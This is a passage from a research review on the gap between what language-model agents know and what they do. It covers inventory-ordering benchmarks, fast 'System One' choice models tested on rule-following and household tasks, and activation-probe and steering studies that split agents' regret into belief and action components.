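On seed 1, the rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The model's skill was (9,101 − 8,539)/(9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26, so it achieved about a quarter of the saving the reference policy made by reading the signs. A negative score means the model would have saved money by following the rule.

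The reference policy is good but not perfect. It considers only three order sizes, while the models can order any number of units up to 100. The models beat it in 33 of 196 scored runs. Even the simple rule beat it on one seed, which Deb and Krishnan left out of the skill averages.

### Similar diagnoses, very different costs

To find out which problems the models had noticed, Deb and Krishnan had another language model, GPT-5 mini, list the conditions that each rationale described as a current problem, then compared these lists with the true states. Detection lag is the number of weeks from the start of a problem to its first mention in a rationale. Among the weeks in which the model correctly named at least one current problem, the knowing-doing rate is the share that still ended in a stockout, meaning that demand exceeded the available stock.

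| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden problems named | 88% | 88% | 87% | 84% |
| Average detection lag, weeks | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average skill | 0.62 | 0.49 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| Median skill | 0.65 | 0.45 | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Seeds on which it beat the rule | 42 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The models named nearly the same share of problems, usually in the week the problems began. DeepSeek and Grok, which had the lowest average skill, were slightly faster than the others, yet on average both did worse than a rule that ignores every sign of a problem. DeepSeek's average slightly understates its typical performance, because some very expensive runs pulled it down and it beat the rule on more than half of the seeds. Grok lost to the rule on most seeds.

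Long disruptions caused the most stockouts. On the 15 seeds that combined lasting port congestion with rising demand, the knowing-doing rate was 34–43%, compared with 7–24% on seeds with short, separate problems. Deb and Krishnan conclude that current models fail mainly at choosing actions (control) rather than at working out what is happening.

### Freezing and overspending

They illustrate this with two runs. On seed 1, Claude Sonnet 5 faced eight weeks of port congestion, the longest the simulator allows, while demand rose. It noticed the long waiting times in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order, planning to reassess "once conditions hopefully ease". By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it still ordered nothing because it counted 104 units in transit as four or five weeks' supply. Those units were stuck in the congestion it had already identified. The shelves were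 empty at the end of four consecutive weeks, which cost between $660 and $823 each.

Deb and Krishnan call this freezing, a case of under-response, but the refusal to order in week 22 probably did little harm. Another sea order would have arrived in week 25 at the earliest, when the 104 units already on their way were more than enough for the two remaining weeks. A sea order could have prevented the shortage only if it had been placed earlier. Flying in 20 units a week would have saved at most $100 a week, the difference between the price of air freight and the cost of missed sales. The model's clearer mistake was its forecast in week 16 that the congestion would soon pass, even though its diagnosis was correct.

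On seed 25, the canal closed for only two weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight, and ordered 80 units on top of 117 already in transit, although it was selling about 20 a week. In week 6 it correctly noted that the canal had reopened, but it had already spent the money. Its skill was −1.45. Deb and Krishnan say that neither run contains a detection error. However, DeepSeek called the disruption "confirmed" in week 4, the first week of the closure, when the traffic figures alone justified only 71% confidence. Unless it had paid $30 for a briefing on the canal's true state, it was overconfident.

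Over-response also explains Claude Sonnet 5's worst results. On each of the nine seeds where its skill was negative, it spent more on air freight than the amount by which it lost to the rule.

GPT-5.4 did the opposite. On 63% of the seeds with serious quality problems, it never ordered an inspection, although it named the problems in its rationales. Deb and Krishnan count this as under-use, but the costs they publish suggest that it was often sensible. In the worst state, 6% of units are defective, so a batch of 20, an ordinary week's supply, contains 1.2 defective units on average. An inspection recovers about 70% of these and saves at most $35 for each ($15 in rework and $20 for a missed sale). The total saving is at most about $29, but the inspection costs $40, so not inspecting a batch of this size was the better choice even after a correct diagnosis.

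### What a correct diagnosis leaves out

Deb and Krishnan also checked the stressed weeks in which the models had named no real problem.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed weeks correctly diagnosed | 74% | 76% | 80% | 69% |
| Stockouts in diagnosed weeks | 26% | 34% | 24% | 26% |
| Stockouts in undiagnosed weeks | 14% | 19% | 12% | 11% |

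Every model ran out of stock more often in the weeks it had diagnosed correctly. Severe problems are easier to notice and also more likely to empty the shelves, so the knowing-doing rate partly measures how bad the weeks were. Deb and Krishnan therefore do not rank the models by it. They could correct for severity by counting how often the reference policy ran out of stock in the weeks each model diagnosed correctly, since every player faces the same events.

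The first row, calculated from the paper's counts, also shows weaker performance than the 84–88% of problems named. A problem counts as named if the model mentions it once, but in 20–31% of stressed weeks the rationale named no real problem.

Neither detection measure penalizes false alarms, so a model that named all six conditions every week would be credited with finding every problem immediately. This is less of a concern for Claude Sonnet 5, because about nine in ten of its air orders on its nine worst seeds coincided with a real disruption. Deb and Krishnan rely on reading individual runs for Grok and DeepSeek. Some of those two models' overspending may have been a response to nonexistent problems, which would be a failure to read the signs.

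A model that names the problem correctly still knows only a small part of what it needs to know. A manager who recognizes port congestion, for example, still has to judge how long it will last and how many units to order. To properly separate not knowing a good policy from failing to carry it out, researchers would have to estimate the model's own probabilities and work out how much of its losses come from its beliefs and how much from its actions, as *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does.

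Deb and Krishnan disclose that the reference policy also has an advantage over the models. It uses the true probabilities that each condition starts, persists and ends, whereas the models receive only a description in words. Even a perfect reasoner without those numbers might therefore score below 1.

Each model played each seed only once. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model as a "capable but volatile" decision-maker in a similar task, so the two runs described here may not be typical. GPT-5.4 beat the rule on 42 seeds and Grok on only 21, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

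The central comparison holds despite these objections. The number of problems noticed cannot explain why GPT-5.4 spent less than Grok, because Grok noticed almost as many and did so slightly sooner. The missing probabilities cannot explain a score below zero, because the simple rule does not use them either. But the experiment does not show that the models knew the right order and failed to place it. They may have had no good way to turn a diagnosis into an order, which would be a lack of strategy availability.

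### Giving the model the probabilities

A later experiment removed most of the reference policy's advantage. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) simulated a supply chain of four companies, all run by the same model. The chain depended on a port that a typhoon might close for three days. The first warning gave the true chance of closure, 50%, and an update four days later changed it to 70% or 30%. The benchmark policies received the same warnings as the model.

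One benchmark had the importer add stock equal to the expected shortage. When the chance rose to 70%, the companies in that chain ordered 14 extra units in total during the warning period. GPT-6.1 Terra ordered 12.5, GPT-6.2 Sol 25.7, Claude Sonnet 5.5 33.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 46.8. Three of the four models therefore over-responded even though they had been told the odds. On average, the warnings raised costs for all four, but with only ten sequences of customer demand, the increase is statistically clear only for the two Claude models. All four ran at a low reasoning setting. Joo and colleagues also found that Sonnet 5.5 took little account of units in transit and ordered more while the port was closed, whereas Sonnet 5 froze.

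Older models made similar errors with a single order. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), GPT-4 ordered 182 units on average when 225 was best, and 175 when 75 was best. People also ordered too few in the first case and too many in the second.

A developer could also run a Bayes filter alongside the model and put the filter's probabilities in the prompt, as *Belief-State Engine* (2026) proposes. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in price negotiations against a simulated opponent whose limit, urgency and attitude were hidden. Adding the exact probabilities closed 18% of the gap to the reference policy for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, but only 1% for Claude Opus 4.7. When the prompt instead revealed the opponent's true characteristics, Grok closed almost all of the gap. Grok could act on facts given as certain much better than on probabilities, although part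 of this gain came from information that no fair player would have.

Recent models can devise good ordering policies when they have the numbers and can run code. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol precise descriptions of inventory problems and access to Python. On average, its programs came within 0.1% of the best benchmark methods or beat them. This does not show that the models in STOCKTAKE, which included the older GPT-5.4, could do the same from a verbal description without running code.

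A supplied-strategy test would help settle the question. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) described a standard ordering rule to Gemini 3 Flash and gave it the rule's recommended order each period, which it could follow or override. The model's score rose from 0.494 to 0.538, while the rule alone scored 0.445. In STOCKTAKE, an evaluator could ask Grok to state a sensible ordering rule, then remind it to use that rule unless it had a clear reason not to. If Grok could state the rule unaided and the reminder raised its skill to zero or higher, its poor score would have come from a production deficiency.

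## Asking an agent about the facts and the action separately

Deb and Krishnan judged what a model had noticed in the stockroom from the rationale it wrote with each order. Some newer models write no rationale, so an evaluator can see only their choices. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested such models by asking separate questions about the facts of a situation and the next action.

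### Models that choose without writing

A System One model receives a situation, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. The name comes from the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to slow deliberation. TypeSafe AI released one called Jev in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), presents it as a component for ordinary software that generates no text and whose possible outputs the programmer defines in advance. An agent can use such a model to choose each step in a fraction of a second.

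Li and colleagues tested seventeen fast systems. Fourteen were System One models, including Jev. The other three were ordinary language models with reasoning switched off, and the researchers read the probability these models gave each listed option. They compared the fast systems with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It took about eleven times as long as Jev and cost about 73 times as much per situation.

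Every system faced the same 19,663 situations. Nearly half came from ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks, and most of the rest from a grid world, a cooking game and customer service. Each situation included the goal and the history of actions and observations, and the options included every action the agent could take. In the simulators, an action counted as correct if it was the first step of any shortest plan that the agent could work out from what it had seen. If the agent had not yet seen an object it needed, any action that would reveal a new place counted as correct.

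### Four possible outcomes

The researchers asked the model about the next action and also about facts, such as where the agent was, what it was holding and whether its last action had succeeded. The model answered each question from the situation alone, without seeing its other answers. The researchers counted the facts as right only if the model answered every factual question correctly.

| Facts | Action | Jev | GPT-6.1 | What remains open |
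|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | 66.0% | 84.4% | Whether the model understood facts that nobody asked about |
| All right | Wrong | 17.3% | 9.9% | Whether the failure lay purely in choosing |
| Some wrong | Right | 10.4% | 4.0% | Whether the misread fact mattered |
| Some wrong | Wrong | 6.4% | 1.7% | Whether the misreading caused the wrong action |

Jev therefore had every probed fact right in 73% of the cases where it chose wrongly, and GPT-6.1 in 85%. These are the lowest and highest figures among the six most accurate systems. The five fast systems in that group range from 73% to 81%.

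These shares partly reflect how often the systems read the facts correctly. Jev answered every probe correctly in 83% of all situations, so about 83% of its errors would have come with the facts right even if its reading had no influence on its actions. The actual share is lower because Jev chose wrongly more often after misreading a fact (38%) than after reading everything correctly (21%). The share also rises with a system's accuracy, and much of that rise occurs because more accurate systems tend to read the facts better.

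The 21% is more informative because, if the situations Jev misread are otherwise no harder than the rest, reading every situation correctly would reduce its rate of wrong actions only from 24% to 21%.

The fourteen fast systems that chose correctly more than half the time all got the facts right and the action wrong in the same 141 situations. Chance alone would not have produced this overlap. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in only 40% of those 141 situations.

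### When the probes are sufficient

A wrong action after correct answers points to a failure in choosing only if the probes cover everything that the choice depends on. Suppose an agent has to fetch a mug, and the probes ask where it is, what it is holding and whether its last action succeeded. In two situations the correct answers are the same: it is in the middle of the kitchen, it is holding nothing, and the last action succeeded. But in the first situation the agent has seen the mug on the shelf, and in the second it has seen the mug in the sink. The right actions are

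$$G(s_1) = \{\text{go to shelf}\}, \quad G(s_2) = \{\text{go to sink}\}, \quad G(s_1) \cap G(s_2) = \emptyset$$

A model could answer all three probes correctly and still not know where to go.

To state the condition generally, take a group $S$ of situations with the same goal, the same rules and the same correct probe answers, and let $G(s)$ be the set of right actions in situation $s$. The probes are sufficient for the group if

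$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset$$

At least one action must be right in every situation that fits the agent's answers. Also asking the agent where it last saw the mug would split the situations in the example into two groups, each with its own right action.

Comparing situations in pairs is not enough to show that some action is right in all of them. If the right actions in three situations are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, every pair has an action in common, but no action is right in all three.

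Without testing any model, an evaluator can check whether the probed facts determine the action. In a small artificial world, the check can cover every possible situation, but in real data a new situation could always be an exception. Even if the facts do determine the action, the model may have no rule for deriving the action from them.

### Applying known rules to known facts

Li and colleagues therefore generated 1,200 situations in which the probes were sufficient and the prompt supplied the rules. In half of them a home robot followed a house protocol, and in the other half a support agent followed a refund policy. Each procedure had four numbered rules and a default action, and the model had to apply the first rule whose condition held.

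The history established eight yes-or-no facts, some of which later events reversed. Four decided which rule applied. Each of the other four was a distractor that made an action outside the procedure look plausible. The model chose among nine actions, only one of which was right.

| What the model received | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 79.1% | 79.7% |
| Full history and the four distractor facts | 75.1% | 70.5% |
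| Full history and the four relevant facts | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| Full history and its own answers to the probes | 96.8% | 95.5% |
| All eight facts without the history | 100% | 99.4% |
| Its own answers, with a program applying the rules | 99.6% | 98.7% |

Jev read the relevant facts almost perfectly from the full history and applied the rules perfectly to a bare list of facts. But it failed about a fifth of the time when it had to do both at once. Its answers to the probes were enough to correct most of these failures.

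The 251 errors Jev made from the full history were of three kinds. In 125 cases it skipped the rule that applied and followed a later one whose condition also held. For example, if rule 1 were to replace damaged goods and rule 3 were to refund late deliveries, it would be an error of this kind to refund a parcel that arrived both damaged and late. In 103 cases Jev acted on a distractor, which would be like giving the customer a loyalty discount that isn't in the policy. In the other 23 it took the default action even though a rule applied. It never followed a rule whose condition was false.

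Rewriting the histories showed that systems can fail for different reasons. Moving the relevant evidence to the end raised Jev's accuracy by 8 to 11 points, and removing the distractors raised it by 8, but Jev still made errors of rule order after either change. Distraction was the main problem for Clef, a System One model from Cloudflare, since removing the distractors raised its accuracy from 59% to 92%.

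Some fast systems hardly had this problem. Gemma-4-31B, an ordinary language model with reasoning switched off, chose correctly from the full history in 99% of cases. GPT-6.1 was correct in 93%, but it had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. Most of the other errors were misreadings, so giving the model its own answers about the facts hardly helped.

### Why a reminder does not help

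Since Jev had the rules and could apply them, its errors when given the full history are failures of strategy use. They would be a production deficiency if a prompt could correct them. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried several prompts on the same version of Jev with a similar task. The history recorded several users joining and leaving projects, and Jev had to say which projects one user belonged to at the end. Jev answered every question about a single event correctly, but was right 61% of the time when it had to combine sixteen events. Telling it to think step by step, describing the procedure or warning it about the usual mistake left the score between 54% and 64%.

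This is probably because Jev answers in a single pass and cannot record intermediate results, whereas a model that writes can list the user's projects after each event. When Qwen3.8-27B could reason in writing, its accuracy on questions that combined at least two events rose from 77% to 96%. The remedy is therefore to divide the task rather than remind the model of the procedure.

The two studies give partly different accounts of what makes combining hard. Li and colleagues point to how relevant evidence is scattered through the history. When Yang and colleagues moved the user's sixteen events together, accuracy barely changed, but it rose to 99% when they also replaced the other users' records with unrelated essays. So in their task, the similar records caused most of the difficulty. Removing distractors helped Jev much less in the rule tasks, so the cause may depend on the task.

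Supplied answers also have to be right. Yang and colleagues gave Jev a summary that left out the latest event. Jev usually chose the outdated result when it was among the options, even though the history contradicted it. A developer who feeds a model's own answers back to it therefore needs to know how often those answers are wrong.

Researchers had found similar failures in models that do write. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of cases in which a model gets two steps right separately but gets the combined question wrong. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 354 mathematics problems selected to show such gaps. On 33–48% of the problems, a model solved every intermediate step separately but never the whole problem, even when the prompt listed the steps and their answers. Removing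 suspected grading errors reduced the range to 24–37%.

A step counted as solved if one of eight attempts was correct, so the models may not have mastered every step counted as solved. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, counting a fact as known only if the model answered consistently across rewordings of the question. This excluded 15–44% of the cases that a single wording would have accepted, but many failures to combine facts remained. The probes in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* had no such check, so some answers counted as correct reading may have been lucky.

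Evidence on whether written reasoning closes the gap is mixed. Written reasoning reduced failures to between a third and a fifth in the small models that Yu and colleagues tested. But on *AgentCoMa* (2025), a set of two-step problems that mix common sense with arithmetic, the gap was just as large in reasoning models as in others.

### Household tasks and missing sub-goals

Household tasks in ALFWorld have no numbered list of rules, so the model has to plan for itself. For 644 situations from these tasks, Li and colleagues used the history to work out everything a planner would need, such as where the agent had last seen each needed object and which places it had not yet searched. They also worked out the next sub-goal, such as taking a needed object or carrying it to its destination. They then added this information to the question about the next action.

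| Added to the question | Jev's accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | |
| Correct facts | 76.9% | 5.3 |
| Correct next sub-goal | 87.9% | 16.3 |
| Correct facts and sub-goal | 92.9% | 21.3 |
| Jev's own answers on the facts and the sub-goal | 78.0% | 6.4 |

Jev already had nearly all of the facts right, so repeating them helped little. But when asked for the next sub-goal, it gave the right one in only 67% of situations, so its own answers helped much less than the correct ones.

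Jev made 183 errors when nothing was added. In 41% of these, it answered every factual question correctly but named the wrong sub-goal. In those cases it seems to have lacked the part of the policy for choosing what to do next given the facts. An evaluator who had asked only about the facts would have mistaken this for a failure to act on knowledge. In another 37%, it got both the facts and the sub-goal right when asked separately but still chose a wrong action. Those cases are closer to failed execution, although the model may have picked the right kind of action for the wrong object.

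The gain of 16 points probably overstates the importance of missing sub-goals. The researchers derived the correct sub-goal from the right actions, so stating it also rules out many of the options. A wrong answer about the sub-goal is also weak evidence by itself. GPT-6.1 gave the expected sub-goal in only 35% of situations but chose the right action in 95%, so it evidently did not need the sub-goal in that form. The evidence that missing sub-goals matter is stronger for Jev, which often named the wrong sub-goal and improved a great deal when given the right one. Clef named the right one in 89% of situations and gained only 6 points when given it.

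Extra facts can even lower accuracy. When the agent had seen one needed object but not another, listing the places it had not yet searched in the prompt cut Gemma's accuracy from 66% to 34%, because it went searching instead of fetching the object it had already found.

### Errors that come from the test

A model can also read the facts correctly and still choose wrongly because of how the test presents the options. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave Jev 1,700 exam questions with the options in eight different orders. Its accuracy varied by less than two percentage points across the orders, but it missed 27% of the questions it had first answered correctly in at least one other order. It missed far fewer when the questions were repeated in the original order.

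The names of options can also affect which one a model chooses. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, swapped the written definitions of two options called "yes" and "no". A model that followed the definitions would have switched names to keep the same meaning. Jev chose the opposite meaning in 32.5% of cases, compared with 2% when the options were named 0 and 1.

These effects alone cannot explain Jev's errors in the rule tasks, because it made no errors choosing among the same nine actions when it had only the facts. They may well contribute to errors in the other situations. In those situations, all fourteen systems saw the options in the same order, so a shared preference for certain positions could explain some of the 141 situations that all of them got wrong. Li and colleagues built versions with reordered options but did not analyse them.

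They checked whether the answer key was too strict. For every action marked wrong in three simulators, they calculated exactly how many steps it added to the shortest way of finishing the task. An action that added none was as good as those in the key. When GPT-6.1 had the facts right but chose an action marked wrong, that action added no steps in 34% of cases in ALFWorld, 64% in the grid world and 96% in the cooking game. Many of the model's supposed errors were therefore not errors, although some of these choices may have been lucky, because the calculation used the positions of objects that the agent had not seen.

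An over-strict key mainly exaggerates how often a strong model chooses wrongly, and has less effect on the 85% figure. GPT-6.1 made about 1,950 errors with the facts right and about 330 after misreading something. If half of the first group were actually optimal choices, the model's total error rate would fall from 11.6% to 6.6%, but the share of errors made with the facts right would fall only to about 75%. Li and colleagues do not publish a corrected share, and could not calculate one for all the situations, because the exact check works only in the simulators.

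Customer service, where no such check is possible, contributed nearly half of GPT-6.1's errors. The answer key there came from recorded conversations that had ended successfully. When the correct step in the key was an action such as changing a booking, often one that the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 replied to the customer instead in 17% of cases and looked something up again in another 5%. These two responses account for 80% of its errors on such steps. A company might prefer an agent that double-checks before changing a booking, but double-checking counts as an error here.

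Mistakes in the answer key for the factual probes had the opposite effect. ALFWorld can put two pieces of furniture in the same spot, such as a countertop and a coffee machine, and the key sometimes listed the one that the history did not mention. Models that read the history correctly were then marked wrong on the facts. Excluding the affected situations raised the share of ALFWorld errors in which the model had answered the factual probes correctly, from 66% to 71% for Jev and from 81% to 89% for Gemma.

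## Measuring beliefs inside the model

Asking a model a separate question starts a new computation, so its answer may not show what information it used when it acted. An activation probe reads a fact from the computation that produced the action, but a fact can be readable inside a model without affecting what the model does.

### Readable facts and facts in use

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. To build a probe, researchers record these lists in many situations where they know the relevant fact, such as whether an agent is holding a key, and train a classifier on them. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

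$$P(\text{key} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers then test the probe on new situations. The model itself stays unchanged.

A small example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that even a perfect probe is little evidence that a network uses the information the probe reads. The network receives three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. One part stores $i+j$, another stores $k$, and a third stores $i+j+k$, but only the third feeds the output. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first part, yet deleting that part would not change the output. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found places in an object-counting image model where changing the activations changed the count, although probes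 could read little about the count there.

To learn whether a model uses a fact, researchers therefore have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction such as $w$, which raises the probe's output for that fact. In patching, they copy in activations from another run.

Such tests sometimes confirm that a model uses what a probe finds. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models long strings of letters generated by a process with a few hidden states. Linear probes recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. Targeted edits to that part of the activations left the models' predictions about as good as before, but inserting an unrelated belief there made the predictions much worse.

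### An agent with a key and a door

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu and colleagues combined probes with an estimate of the agent's objective. The agent, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights called gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid. At each step, the prompt showed the whole grid and said whether the agent had the key, and the model reasoned in writing before moving left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs.

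The researchers measured beliefs at the end of the prompt, where they also made the model choose without reasoning, and again at the end of the reasoning, just before the actual choice. Separate probes read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers multiplied the three results to get a probability for each of the 142 possible states.

To estimate values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to what it seems to want. They gave each state $s$ a value $g(s)$, a weighted sum of the model's average activations in that state. If action $a$ leads to state $s_a$, the predicted probability of choosing it is

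$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{g(s_a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{g(s_{a'})}}$$

They then adjusted the weights to make the model's actual choices as probable as possible.

### Splitting the regret in two

The researchers measured regret in these inferred values, not in rewards. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$, and let $q(s)$ be the probability that the probes assign to $s$. The expected regret of the chosen action $a^*$ is

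$$\Delta = \sum_s q(s)\left[\max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^*)\right]$$

This compares the agent with someone who knows the true state, which is too strict if the agent is uncertain. A fairer comparison is with the best single action under the agent's own belief, whose expected value is $V = \max_a \sum_s q(s)\,Q(s,a)$. Adding and subtracting $V$ splits the regret:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{V - \sum_s q(s)\,Q(s,a^*)}_{R} + \underbrace{\sum_s q(s)\max_a Q(s,a) - V}_{I}$$

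$R$, the belief-action gap, is the loss from not choosing the best action given the belief. $I$, the value of the missing information, is the amount the agent could gain by learning the true state before choosing. Neither $R$ nor $I$ can be negative.

Suppose an agent is 70% sure that it has the key. The door is above it, and the key's starting position is to its left.

| | Has the key (70%) | Does not have it (30%) | Expected value |
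|---|---|---|---|
| Go up to the door | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Go left for the key | 4 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Best action in each state | 10 | 8 | 9.4 |

If the agent goes left, $R$ is 7.0 − 5.2 = 1.8 and $I$ is 9.4 − 7.0 = 2.4, for a total regret of 4.2. If it goes up, $R$ is zero even if it turns out not to have the key, because going up was the best choice given its beliefs. A better rule for choosing would reduce $R$, and better information would reduce $I$.

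### More consistent choices, less certain beliefs

Okcu and colleagues found that $R$ fell after reasoning, while the value of missing information and the uncertainty of the decoded beliefs rose. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when one state has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

| | All decisions: before | All decisions: after | New states only: before | New states only: after |
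|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of missing information $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Entropy of decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

The last two columns are the fairer test, because about three quarters of all decisions came from states the researchers had trained the probes on. Total regret barely changed in the new states.

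The researchers conclude that reasoning made the model's actions fit its beliefs better without giving it a sharper picture of the grid. The rise in $I$ needs careful interpretation, however, because the model had complete information in its prompt, and the uncertainty is in the probes' readings. In new states, the probes identified the exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after it. The activations just before an answer may carry more information about the decision and less about the situation. *Why2Speak* (2026) found this pattern in a model deciding whether to intervene. Information about the type of situation faded during reasoning, and the decision became readable only near the end.

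The fall in $R$ is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted the values to the same kind of behaviour that they then used $R$ to assess. If the fitted values explained every choice, $R$ would be close to zero by construction. A large $R$ can therefore mean either that the agent acted against its beliefs or that the fitted values are wrong. They often seem to be wrong, since they predicted only 29% of choices in new states before reasoning and 45% after it. Guessing among the four moves would get 25%. A better fit after reasoning would tend to lower $R$ even if the agent had become no more consistent. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so regret may not be on the same scale in both.

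The shortest route from every cell in the grid is known, so $R$ could be computed from true distances to the goal. This would remove the circularity, but it would assume that the agent wants to reach the goal quickly. The researchers used shortest routes for a different check, in a separate four-room grid. They trained the value model to predict the best moves instead of the agent's moves, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 96%. They take this as a sign that the activations support a better ranking of moves than the agent's behaviour shows. But the best moves follow a regular pattern, so they are probably easier to learn than the agent's moves from any accurate description of the grid.

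### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues measured when the model settled on an action by interrupting its reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and forcing it to choose. On average, the action it eventually took had a probability of 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning and 92% in the last quarter. In the median decision, the model's top choice stopped changing 49% of the way through. When the reasoning stated an explicit conclusion, the statement typically came about 520 tokens after the top choice had stopped changing.

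Some decisions form even earlier. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before the tested reasoning models had written any reasoning, a linear probe could sometimes predict whether they would call a tool.

In the grid world, the model's preferred action rarely changed at the same time as the accuracy of its beliefs about its surroundings. The researchers had the model answer six questions throughout its reasoning: whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Of 682 changes in preferred action, only 14 coincided with an answer becoming right or wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. However, these answers don't fully determine the best move, because two cells with the same surrounding walls can require different moves, so the model may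 have misjudged the route without getting any of the six facts wrong.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's choice. They gave the model the grid from one decision with the reasoning from another, or added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. They also edited the activations over the last twelve tokens of reasoning, where a probe could measure how decided the model was.

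| Change | Choices that moved to the intended action |
|---|---|
| Most of the reasoning from another decision | 69% |
| One sentence naming the second choice as correct | 63–100% |
| A direction associated with the intended action, added to the activations | 3.6% |
| A random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| All activations over the twelve tokens, copied from another decision | 21% |

The added sentence worked every time when the probability of the eventual action was below 70%, and least often when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in about 10% of cases. The model's written reasoning therefore influenced its choice, even when that reasoning described a different situation.

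The model may have used its beliefs about the grid even though the edits had little effect. The edits targeted the choice of action, not the decoded position, key or door, so the study didn't test whether changing one of those beliefs would change the move. They also left all but the last twelve tokens of the reasoning untouched. The median reasoning was 1,480 tokens long, so the model could usually still draw on almost all of it.

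gpt-oss-20b may also be hard to steer because it is a reasoning model. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that steering often reversed the answers of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models but had little effect on a reasoning model. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no steering direction known to work on gpt-oss-20b, and they limit their negative result to the edits they tried.

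### Beliefs about opponents

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, edited the beliefs themselves. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in games where each player has to infer something hidden. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The prompt gives the payoffs and all past moves, but not the fixed probability with which the opponent chooses A. The other games were a three-player version of poker and The Chameleon, in which all players but one know a secret word.

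The researchers compared linear probes with the model's own answers to questions about the hidden facts. The probes were more accurate for four of the five quantities tested, including the opponent's strategy and an opponent's card. The exception was the secret word, for which they had to use a cruder, untrained readout.

A probe might do some of the inference itself, so the researchers also trained a linear predictor on the payoffs and past moves alone. This predictor came close to the probe for the opponent's strategy, which is hardly more than the share of past moves that were A. For harder quantities, such as the theoretically optimal mix of moves, the predictor did no better than chance while the probe did well, so the model must have done some of the computation.

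Steering had a modest effect. The researchers steered the model's activations towards a different belief about the opponent and checked whether the model then acted more as it does when that belief is true. In the repeated games, it did so in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, the result was close to chance.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but did not consistently raise their payoffs. So the models may also have needed the rule for using the belief, which is to weight each payoff by the probability of the opponent's move and choose the action with the higher total. A supplied-strategy test could add that rule to the prompt.

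### How much the unused belief was worth

For their central result, which involves no editing, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best action given the decoded belief in each of 1,000 repeated games and compared its expected payoff with the model's. The calculated action did better in about 95% of games, but that count includes tiny gains, so even a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would count as improvable. The size of the gains is more informative. Llama's play covered only 34% of the distance from random choice to the best possible play, and acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

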